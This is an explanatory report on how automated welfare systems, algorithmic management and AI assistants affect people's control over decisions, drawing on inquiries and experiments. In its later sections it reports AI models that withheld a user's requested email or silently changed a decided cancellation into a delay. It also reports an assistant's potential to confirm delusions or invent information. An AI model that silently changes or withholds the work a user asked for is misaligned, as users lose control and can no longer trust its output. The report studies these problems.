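Australia has had similar trouble with compensation under a newer scheme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which tracks whether unemployed people meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. An app shows their standing as a green, orange or red zone, and software can suspend their payments. In one quarter, Carney reports, 194,670 of the 641,135 people subject to these requirements had a payment suspended. Only about 50 decisions a quarter impose the heaviest penalty, permanent loss of income support.

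The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concerns 964 people whose payments the authorities unlawfully cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of this group, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service. The government reviewed the cases and began paying compensation, but the Ombudsman found it unfair that people claiming for further losses had to retrieve old records themselves when the agency had made the error. This requirement resembles the Robodebt demand for old payslips, except that claimants now needed the documents to get compensation.

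The Ombudsman also found that automatic suspensions undermine people's ability to challenge penalties, and recommended giving them five days to make contact or offer a valid reason before their money stops. Payments now stop first, so claimants have to argue their case while already short of money for food or a phone.

### Was it automation or policy?

Officials knew that Robodebt was legally doubtful before it began, because a government lawyer advised in 2014 that debts from averaged income might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the summary by the Attorney-General's Department, officials in a department under intense pressure to find savings later removed references to averaging from the proposal that went to the Cabinet. In 2017 a minister had staff add a manual step before an averaged debt was calculated. This did not help because the person doing it still had to apply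 the same unlawful method, and the averaging continued for more than two years.

Robodebt was also less automated than its nickname suggests. Its online component worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. Staff had used income averaging before Robodebt, though seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

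But automation greatly increased the number of people harmed. According to Carney, staff had raised about 20,000 debts a year, while the automated scheme raised 20,000 a week at its peak. The software let the department accuse people at that rate without checking first. Doing the same work by hand would have required a huge number of extra investigators, some of whom would probably have noticed that the figures made no sense.

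Imagining officials applying the same rules by hand makes it easier to separate the effects of policy from those of automation. Universal Credit's double-payday problem would remain, because it follows from the decision to assess income by the month, though a clerk might have looked at Tess's payslips. The Dutch repayment rule would have been just as ruinous, and officials and judges did apply it. The risk model influenced, in a discriminatory way, who faced that rule. Robodebt's arithmetic would have been equally wrong by hand, but officials could hardly have applied it to half a million people.

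In the Australian compliance scheme, the software was stricter than the policy. Parliament had made a compulsory penalty discretionary, which required an official to consider the person's circumstances, but nobody programmed the change, so the system kept applying the old rule. *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* (Griffiths, 2021) raises a related concern about Britain, that rigid features of the software may limit the options for reforming the benefit.

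On this evidence, the severity of the harm is due more to policy, while its scale and the difficulty of reaching anyone who could correct it are due more to automation. Nobody has measured the two contributions, and they affect each other, since a government may adopt a harsher policy because software makes it affordable to enforce. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's legal reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons why such schemes arise. Bennett and colleagues similarly accept that clearer statements and faster dispute resolution would not change low benefit levels or tough conditions.

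### Automated services that claimants prefer

Robodebt and the Dutch affair are well documented because they went badly wrong and led to public inquiries. Automated services that pay benefits on time don't prompt inquiries, so these cases provide little evidence about the typical service.

Even Universal Credit's monthly calculation has supporters among claimants. Under the older tax credits, people had to estimate their yearly income and keep the estimate up to date, and could end the year owing money if it was wrong. One claimant Bennett and colleagues interviewed thought the monthly calculation was a great idea by comparison, because it responded to his situation at the time. A person with a regular monthly salary and an employer who reports it accurately might rarely have to think about the calculation.

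Participants in the Newcastle study mentioned convenience, discretion and some reduction in bias as advantages of dealing with the DWP online. Several valued the permanent written record, which claimants could use in a dispute. An official could deny what had been said on the phone, but not a message in the journal. Participants also said that staff ranged from kind to horrible, and a claimant who has dealt with horrible staff may find a web form less humiliating. Of the 66 people surveyed, 54 had not needed help to make their first claim. However, the researchers found many of them through an online research panel, and people on such panels are likely to be comfortable with websites.

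Automation can also remove a burden altogether. Bennett and colleagues cite research on programmes that use existing government data to enrol eligible people automatically, which moves the work from the citizen to the state. Automatic enrolment gives people less control over the benefit in the strict sense of contingency, because they receive it whether or not they act. But it seems unlikely that many feel powerless as a result, since they have the money and can spend the hours they would have lost to the form on something they chose.

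## Is a decision by an algorithm felt differently from the same decision by a person?

Often it is. In several experiments, people felt more controlled by software than by a person doing the same job, or thought the software's decisions were less fair. But the difference was very small in an experiment with 1,654 university employees. It also depends on the kind of decision, as people object much more to software that judges them than to software that assigns tasks.

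An experimenter can isolate the effect of believing that an algorithm made a decision by giving everyone the same decision and telling a random half that a person made it and the other half that software did. If the two halves react differently, the likely cause is what they believe about who or what made the decision. Surveys of couriers and interviews with benefit claimants can't isolate this effect.

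### Procedural justice

Many of these experiments measure *procedural justice*, the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision. Employees can think a promotion process was fair or unfair whether or not they got the promotion.

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) summarises earlier research which found that people tend to see a procedure as fair when it is consistent, free of personal bias and based on accurate information. Software has an advantage in consistency because it scores the last application of the day by the same rule as the first. It may also seem less biased than a manager with favourites. But people may doubt that its information is accurate if they think it can't take account of tact, leadership or a difficult year.

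In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) list three related judgements: whether people get what they deserve (distributive justice), whether the decider treats them with respect (interactional justice), and whether the explanation is candid and thorough (informational justice).

Fairness ratings are only indirect evidence about people's sense of control, because a process can be fair without giving people any control over the outcome. For example, a lottery for Saturday shifts treats everyone alike, but nobody can influence who wins.

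### Monitoring by software and by a person

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It reports four experiments on monitoring and evaluation, three of which measured *perceived autonomy*. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether the monitoring made them feel controlled or too closely observed, and scores ran from 1 to 7 (most autonomous). The scale covers one episode of monitoring rather than life in general, and it partly measures how intrusive people found the monitoring.

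In the first experiment, 107 Americans who had been monitored both by software and by a person wrote about one occasion of each. They remembered less autonomy under software (2.81) than under a person (3.32), a gap of 0.32 standard deviations. They also reported a stronger wish to resist the software, for instance by gaming or avoiding it. However, the experiment did not hold the decision fixed, so someone might have compared exam software that accused them of cheating with a manager who once sat in on a meeting.

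The second experiment came closer. In groups on Zoom, 157 students thought up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was just a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. The students then had five minutes to invent attractions on their own. Those under the supposed AI averaged 6.1, compared with 8.4 for those under the assistant, a gap of 0.52 standard deviations. When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 31% of the students under the supposed AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those under the assistant.

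The assistant had delivered the message aloud and then left, while the feed stayed in the room and sent text, and this difference alone might have made the AI seem more oppressive. So in their third experiment, with 117 participants, Schlund and Zitek had both monitors appear without video, stay throughout and send the same kind of written message. The AI group rated their autonomy at 3.91 and the human group at 4.61, a gap of 0.70 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the human group would report more autonomy than a random member of the AI group about 69% of the time. Because the sample was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 1.07 standard deviations.

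The AI group again produced fewer ideas (6.2 against 7.7). Seven of its 60 members criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the 57 people in the other group. Schlund and Zitek had expected lower autonomy to explain both results. It statistically accounted for the criticism, though that finding depends on only seven critics. It did not account for the lower output, because people's autonomy scores did not predict how many ideas they produced. The AI may instead have unsettled or distracted them.

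Schlund and Zitek suggest that people feel constrained by software because they expect it to misread them. They mention a student who said she tried "to become like a mannequin during tests" because she worried that exam-monitoring software would flag innocent movements. People also tend to overestimate how well other people understand their intentions, so human monitors may seem safer than they are. On this account, that overestimate is part of the reason monitoring by software feels more constraining than monitoring by a person.

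### Feedback instead of evaluation

For the fourth experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. Half read that the purpose was to evaluate their performance, and the other half that it was to give them feedback to help them develop. These were their average autonomy scores:

| Purpose of the monitoring | Algorithm | Person |
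|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Developmental feedback | 3.18 | 3.03 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomous under the algorithm than under a person, by 0.30 standard deviations. They felt slightly more autonomous under the algorithm when the purpose was feedback, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Intentions to quit followed a similar pattern, although the difference between algorithm and person fell just short of statistical significance even for evaluation.

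Changing the purpose from evaluation to feedback raised autonomy under the algorithm by 0.69 points, nearly twice the 0.36-point gap between the algorithm and the person. How the company used the results mattered more to these participants than who analysed the calls. All four averages were still below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people felt controlled under every version of the monitoring.

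An employer can't get this benefit just by changing the label. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a company promises feedback and then uses the scores to evaluate people. Many systems both give feedback and evaluate people. A courier's app might suggest how to improve a delivery time and use the same time to rank the courier.

### Decisions that seem to need a person

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, tested whether the reaction depends on the kind of decision. In 2016, 228 people in the United States each read about one worker and one decision, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two of the decisions seemed mechanical, and two seemed to need human judgement. The participants rated how fair the decision was to the worker, from 1 to 7:

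| Decision | Manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a maintenance task in a factory | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Call a barista in with a few hours' notice | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choose job applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluate a call-centre worker from recordings | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Participants found algorithms less fair than people for hiring and evaluation. Lee had predicted the opposite, because those decisions leave more room for human bias. Participants thought that software would look for keywords, miss what it couldn't count and misjudge tone of voice. Some thought it demeaning for a machine to assess a person. A minority said that an algorithm could prevent favouritism.

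The gaps for the two mechanical decisions were small enough to be due to chance. But each version of each scenario had fewer than 30 readers on average, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The results for the barista's case are compatible with a gap of a full point.

The barista's low scores show how much the policy itself matters. Most participants objected to the short notice, whether a manager or an algorithm gave it. When a manager made the decision, the barista's case scored 2.25 points lower than the factory worker's, a bigger difference than the one between manager and algorithm in hiring.

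Lee's results may also help explain the weak relationship between algorithmic management and autonomy in the AIM-WORK survey. The software is most commonly used for scheduling, where people seem to care less about whether a person or an algorithm decides.

### Being reduced to a number

Newman and colleagues argue that people object to automated judgement because they see algorithms as *reductionist*, meaning that algorithms turn a person's qualities into numbers and ignore the context.

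In one experiment, 199 people recruited online read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. They rated the process as less fair when an algorithm chose the workers (4.21 out of 7) than when managers did (4.92), a gap of 0.50 standard deviations. Participants assumed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 against 6, but that it considered qualities such as leadership and attitude towards clients less. This second belief statistically explained part of the gap in fairness ratings.

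The objection persisted when people had more information. In another experiment, 197 students read a detailed account of a performance review that drew on sales, customer surveys and other data, along with a video in which employees could put their results in context. The students rated the review as less fair, by 0.39 standard deviations, when an algorithm conducted it. They were also much more inclined to think that an algorithmic review would reduce them to a number or lose information about them.

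Another 213 students prepared for a recorded interview that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Each was told that either an algorithm or a human professional would score them, and some also read the scoring criteria, such as insightful ideas, posture and tone of voice. Students who didn't see the criteria rated the algorithm and the professional about equally fair. Seeing the criteria made the professional seem fairer but not the algorithm, resulting in a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. Publishing criteria may therefore do little to make an employer seem fairer if software applies them. Minor human involvement may not help much either, since letting staff adjust an algorithm's bonus decisions by up to 10% made little difference to perceived fairness.

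The effect was much smaller among real employees. Newman and colleagues emailed staff at a large private university, who already knew that changes to personnel practices were coming, and 1,654 of them completed a survey about a possible new process for promotions, layoffs and pay. Those who read that an algorithm would decide gave the process an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.52 among those who read that a human team would. The gap is 0.11 standard deviations, so a random member of the human-team group would give a higher rating than a random member of the algorithm group only about 53% of the time.

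The survey also varied the information used to make the decisions. A process that considered hours worked, profitability and project completion seemed 0.18 standard deviations less fair than one that considered leadership, attitudes and potential. The type of information therefore mattered at least as much as whether software or people made the decision. Employees can also feel reduced to numbers when a human team looks only at numbers.

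The university result deserves more weight than the online one because the sample was eight times as large and the employees were thinking about their own employer. But about one in six invited employees took part, and nobody lost a job or a raise under the new process. The employees may also have distrusted personnel decisions in general, since both averages were below the midpoint.

### What explanations add

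A rejected applicant may care less about who decided than about what to do next. Binns and colleagues tested four styles of explanation for automated decisions about things like loans, promotions and car insurance, all of which went against the person:

- **Input influence** shows how strongly each factor counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity** shows how much a factor would have to change to alter the decision.
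- **Case-based** describes a similar person from the past.
- **Demographic** gives statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

In a laboratory study, 19 people thought aloud as they read the cases. Several found the decisions impersonal, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Participants were more willing to accept a refusal when the explanation identified something the applicant could realistically change. From a sensitivity explanation, an applicant might learn that an extra £2,000 of income would have secured the loan, which shows something about how the outcome depends on their actions. One participant said a demographic explanation contained "no information you can do anything with".

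The online results were less clear. Among 325 people who each saw one style of explanation or none, the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same unsuccessful applicant, and they thought the decision least fair when the explanation was case-based, particularly compared with sensitivity explanations. The first set-up is closer to ordinary life, where an applicant usually gets one letter from one lender.

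Binns and colleagues did not include a human decider, so their study can't show whether people would judge the same explanation differently if it came from a person. They also did not measure voice, the chance to express one's views during the procedure, which is the aspect of fairness most closely related to control. They dropped a standard question about it, partly because participants found it hard to apply to a computer.

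### When people accept software more readily

Some people would rather be watched by software than by a person. Schlund and Zitek cite research in which, when tracking was mainly meant to help people improve, those using a device such as a smart badge felt more autonomous if an algorithm gave them feedback than if a person did. With an algorithm, no human observer could think less of them, which may also be why some benefit claimants prefer a web form to an interview.

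People can also prefer software when the alternative is a biased or hostile person. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found that workers were more productive under AI management when they valued its impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to treat them unfairly. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which people judged coercive behaviour as more just when it came from a computer than from a person.

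Dong and colleagues' own experiment used real pay and working AI managers. They recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft and gave them three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined the player's pay. Some players had a human manager, who was another skilled player. Others had an AI that followed rules about how fast they progressed, or an AI trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos. In a fourth group, a human manager received recommendations from the rule-based AI.

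| Manager | Beginner (0¢) | Intermediate (20¢) | Advanced (50¢) | Average pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less than those under a human manager, but on average they found their ratings just as fair and reported similar motivation. The video-trained AI cut pay by about 60%, and its workers found it less fair and lost some motivation.

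Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from an impersonal system. Workers with human managers thought a rating was much fairer when it matched or exceeded their opinion of themselves. Under a rule-based AI, this effect was less than half as strong. Dong and colleagues worry that software could let employers underpay people without provoking the protests that would restrain a human manager.

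A simpler explanation for at least part of the result may be that the AI and human managers gave different ratings. The rule-based AI almost never gave the top rating, but it gave the bottom one only half as often as human managers did. Most workers (61%) had described themselves as intermediate players, and the AI usually rated them the same way. Workers also couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't find out that those with human managers earned more. Because the decisions differed between managers, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having an AI decide.

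The outcome can also affect perceived fairness about as much as who makes the decision. In the first experiment by Newman and colleagues, participants judged promotions fairer than layoffs by 0.44 standard deviations, close to the 0.50 gap between managers and algorithms. Binns and colleagues dropped a scenario about passengers losing their seats on overbooked flights because almost all laboratory participants thought it very unfair.

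Overall, the negative reaction is more common. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, combined 21 business and management studies with 7,818 participants. People saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and more threatening than human ones, and were less attracted to organisations that used algorithms to decide. The results varied between cultures but not with participants' average age or the proportion of women. An average can hide large differences between tasks, however. The four fairness gaps in Lee's study average 1.2 points, but two are only about 0.3.

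### From short tasks to years of decisions

These experiments are good evidence that whether a person or an algorithm makes a decision can affect people's feelings, but much weaker evidence about the effect on a warehouse worker after three years. A gap of 0.70 standard deviations after a few minutes on Zoom could fade within a week or grow as the consequences accumulate. The experiments also can't show whether software makes people feel powerless in life generally, because none of them used the mastery scale.

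The reaction may fade as algorithmic decisions become more familiar. In the promotion and layoff experiment by Newman and colleagues, participants rated how typical each process was, giving the algorithm 38 out of 100 and the managers 67. People who found a process more typical also tended to find it fairer. Automated decisions have since become more common. Lee's participants answered in 2016, and Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before ChatGPT was available. Lee expected people's views of which tasks need a person to change, as they had when computers learned to recognise speech. Dong and colleagues found milder reactions in a more recent study, but this doesn't establish that attitudes have shifted, because the task, the participants and the pay were also different.

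Hypothetical scenarios may also exaggerate the dislike of software. Dong and colleagues point out that many participants react to an imagined AI, and that imagining one can be more unpleasant than dealing with one. But scenarios can understate the distress too, because someone reading about a stranger's dismissal doesn't lose any income.

More importantly, holding the decision fixed removes much of what people lose when software replaces a manager. In Schlund and Zitek's third experiment, the human monitor was a name on a screen who sent a written message. Dong and colleagues sensibly turned off communication between workers and human managers to isolate the effect of who made the decision, but this meant that no worker could explain a bad result or ask for another chance. An experiment that gives a barista the same shift either way can't measure the effect of losing the chance to persuade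 a manager to change it.

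## Can people lose control without feeling it?

People can lose control without feeling it. In one experiment, most participants sent a letter announcing a different decision from the one they had told an AI assistant to carry out, yet they rated that assistant no pushier than one that followed instructions. People also sometimes feel they have lost control when they haven't, and they may give up when one more request would have got them what they wanted.

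In most experiments that compare algorithms with human decision-makers, participants know who or what made the decision. But people who ask an AI assistant for help may not notice how much it has influenced them, because they make the request and press "send" themselves.

| | Feels in control | Feels powerless |
|---|---|---|
| **Has agency** | A benefit claimant challenges a penalty, expecting to win, and officials remove it. | A suspended driver gives up, unaware that the platform restores most accounts on appeal. |
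| **Lacks agency** | A man sends a letter without noticing that his assistant has changed his decision. | A claimant asks three organisations to correct a wrong earnings figure, and none of them does. |

Each example concerns a single outcome, which a general measure such as the mastery scale would probably not pick up.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

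Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could wrongly tell her that the land is degraded scrub, which distorts her beliefs. It could lead her to put economic growth first when she cares more about wildlife, which distorts her value judgement. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she then submits unread.

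This definition leaves out part of agency, which is how much power people have to change their situation. It covers only whether they see that situation accurately and act on their own values, so a prisoner who does both counts as empowered.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't.

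Software did the reading, so that no researcher saw an individual's conversation. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
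|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case of distorted beliefs, the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information. In a severe case of distorted actions, the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

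The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary gives 9.5% for relationships), as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses the assistant mainly to discuss a marriage.

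The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

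Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but this is partly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversation favourably, and someone who believes in a conspiracy that doesn't exist has no reason to feel misled.

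A thumbs up doesn't measure whether these users felt in control, though, and nobody asked them. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The severity ratings are also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a loose test. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so the rates don't show how many people were affected.

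Whether these users lost control at all is also debatable, since most of them asked for what they got. If a man asks for help with a difficult message, likes the draft and sends it, he has used the assistant to do what he wanted. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not necessarily disempowering. Users who asked whether to shower or eat first seem less likely to have been delegating freely, though the assistant may have been helping with a problem it didn't cause.

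The paper's first two researchers are listed as staff of Anthropic, which has an interest in how its product looks. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves, and it has begun letting outside institutions design studies of its usage data.

### When an assistant changes the decision

A controlled experiment can show more clearly whether people did what they meant to do. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) asked 360 Americans to manage an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. They wrote a letter with an AI assistant encouraging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out most of the money. All participants then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

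Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, it wrote the cancellation letter they asked for, and 53 sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it didn't mention the change. In this group, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing.

Participants who got the altered letter hardly noticed any pressure. Asked how much the assistant had tried to change their mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average rating of 2.37, compared with 2.57 among those whose assistant had simply obeyed. When the assistant openly objected to the cancellation or asked permission to give its view, average ratings were between 3.90 and 4.60.

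Some of the 45 may not have lost control. The whole letter was on the screen, and they could ask for changes. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, so they may have read the letter and decided that suspending was a better idea. Of the people with the obedient assistant, 43% also changed their minds and ended up preferring a suspension, without any interference. The clearest cases of lost control are the other 11, who sent the suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel. Nobody had real money at stake, which may have made people read less carefully.

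Real assistants sometimes make such changes. Yang had six AI models discuss a company's plan to sell shares to the public. The user then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the email as instructed only nine times, withheld it 45 times, and 36 times wrote one that turned the decision into a pause or delay. The results varied widely between models, and companies have since released newer ones. Yang also designed the conversation to make the final request conflict with the user's earlier reasoning, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

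### Adopting an AI's judgement as one's own

An assistant can also influence a decision before the person makes it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered without outside influence. Another answered on a video call after hearing actors unanimously choose options that most people would reject. Two more groups heard recordings of a robotic voice, which they thought was an AI, choose those same options. One of these groups heard no explanation for the choices, and the other heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

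The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that didn't, by 0.80 standard deviations. The experiment detected no difference between its influence and that of the human majority, but with only about 40 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate one.

Participants also wrote down each answer privately. Among those who faced the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often went along with the group while privately disagreeing. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed, so those participants seem to have believed the answers they gave.

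In an interview afterwards, one of them said the AI had given a hint, but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine." A participant in the human-majority group also described the decision as their own. The researchers interviewed about 20 people from each group and used their comments as illustrations, so it isn't clear how common this feeling was. Research by Krügel and others in 2023, which Venerina and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that people underestimate such influence. Participants tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice but thought they had made up their own minds.

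The Russian experiment warrants caution for two reasons. First, its measure of conformity is hard to interpret, because the researchers describe the uninfluenced group's answers as the baseline but treat answers closer to that baseline as *more* conformist. Second, people ordinarily change their minds after hearing arguments, and someone who weighs a reason and finds it convincing has arguably exercised agency, whether the reason came from a friend or a machine. It is more worrying if people accept a conclusion just because it comes with something that sounds like a reason, but the experiment didn't include bad arguments to test for this.

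### Why automation in a cockpit feels different

In laboratory studies of automation, people usually notice when a machine takes over. In the flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, participants felt less responsible as the autopilot did more, even when they pressed the final button themselves. Their feelings matched how much control they had, but the researchers point out that this is not always so when it is unclear who is in control.

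The participants in Yang's experiment also gave the final approval, but an altered letter is harder to spot than an autopilot that visibly changes heading, because the letter looks like the one the person asked for. Racing drivers, like the simulator's participants, can feel the machine intervene. Some Formula 1 drivers complained in 2026 about AI helping to decide when their engines deliver power, according to FAI's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026).

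The number of options people can see also affects their sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with machines, describes an experiment in which participants had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose between the most actions and the weakest when only one was available. An assistant that steers its user leaves all the options in view, so it doesn't change this cue to how much control the user has.

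In a technique called *forcing*, a magician appears to offer a free choice of card while guiding the spectator to a particular one. Experiments have found that spectators can still feel they chose freely. Toida (2026) argues in *Forced Yet Free* that researchers therefore need to separate the question of whether a person's action caused the result from the question of whether the choice was their own. Intentional binding, the shrinking of the perceived time between an action and its outcome, relates to the first question. A spectator could show normal binding between turning over a card and seeing it, even though the magician had picked the card.

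People can also feel more in control when a machine works better. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes three experiments in which people reported less sense of agency with more automation, but more with a more reliable system. They also took more risks when the system was reliable, partly because of their greater sense of agency. That feeling may be accurate, since a reliable machine is more likely to carry out an instruction as intended, but people could also mistake the machine's competence for their own.

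However, people can feel less in control even when they get the right result. Didion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a little help from a computer didn't reduce people's sense of agency, but a lot of help did, even when it helped them reach their goals.

### Feeling powerless with a way out

Suppose a platform restores 60% of suspended accounts when drivers appeal and 5% when they don't. An appeal raises a driver's chances by 55 percentage points, so drivers have considerable control over the outcome. But the appeal link is hard to find, and only 100 of 1,000 suspended drivers appeal. If the other 900 had equally good cases, about 495 of them lost accounts that an appeal would have saved. Many of them might sincerely say in a survey that they could have done nothing.

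An option nobody tells you about gives you some agency, but less than one you can easily find, because agency depends on what people can find out as well as on their formal rights. A driver who could find the appeal form in five minutes has more agency than one who would need a lawyer to discover it. Both have more than a driver whose platform accepts no appeals, but all three might feel equally powerless.

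Yang's experiment is weak evidence that people leave such options unused. When the assistant openly resisted writing the cancellation letter, participants could get it immediately by repeating the request. Only 47% to 60% of them sent the letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant obeyed at once. Some were probably persuaded to keep the investment, and Yang didn't ask whether the others felt unable to insist, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from a sense of powerlessness.

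In safety-critical work, feeling that they have lost control might even cause people to lose it. Operators who mostly watch an automated system can struggle to take over when it fails, and *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a possible example. Some researchers have proposed that a weakened sense of agency is one cause, but operators also get out of practice and lose track of what the machine is doing, and either could cause the same difficulty.

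### Surveys about control over AI

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had.

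These answers could well be accurate. People can refuse to use a chatbot, but they usually can't stop an employer from screening their job application with one. The question is also much narrower than one about people's sense of control over their lives in general.

People may also misjudge their control because they don't know where AI is in use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. About half said they never used chatbots, and the most common major reason was lack of interest, which sounds like a free choice. Yet 60% of all adults said they read AI summaries in search results, and 10% weren't sure whether they had.

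The same survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. The change in attitudes to government seems partly political. Lack of confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

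### Why complaints and satisfaction can mislead

Suppose two platforms each wrongly suspend 100 drivers. One explains how to appeal, gets 40 complaints and restores 35 accounts. The other hides the appeal process, gets five complaints and restores two accounts. A regulator who counted only complaints would conclude that the second platform treats its drivers better, although the first gives them far more control.

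Satisfaction has a similar weakness. The users who gave a thumbs up to conversations that confirmed their false beliefs were satisfied, and many of the participants who sent a letter they hadn't asked for may have been too. A company that trained its assistant to maximise such ratings could make people feel more in control without giving them more control.

Researchers therefore need to record what people wanted, what happened and what people believe about it. In Yang's experiment, participants stated their decision in advance, so researchers could check whether the letter carried it out. The assistant that changed the decision did almost as well as the one that obeyed when counting all letters sent (87% against 88%), but far worse when counting only letters that carried out the original decision (12% against 88%).

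Questions about whether people believe they were in control should be more specific than "Did you feel in control?" Toida distinguishes "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided", and a person might agree with the first two but not the third. Asking again some weeks later would also help, because people often rate a drafted message before they know how the recipient will react.

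For suspensions and benefits decisions, the relevant facts are how many people knew they could appeal, how many did, and how often appeals succeeded. The success rate alone is not enough to show how often decisions are wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A platform or agency could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

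## What gives people back a sense of control?

Employees who have a say in how their company runs report much less loss of autonomy when software manages them. People who use an algorithm accept it far more readily if they can change its output slightly, and people subject to its decisions find it fairer if they can contest the result. The evidence that explanations alone help is weaker. Human reviewers do overrule software, but they don't always improve its decisions. EU law provides some version of most of these remedies, though 23 of the 27 member states missed the December 2026 deadline for the law that would help platform workers most.

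### Influence over company decisions

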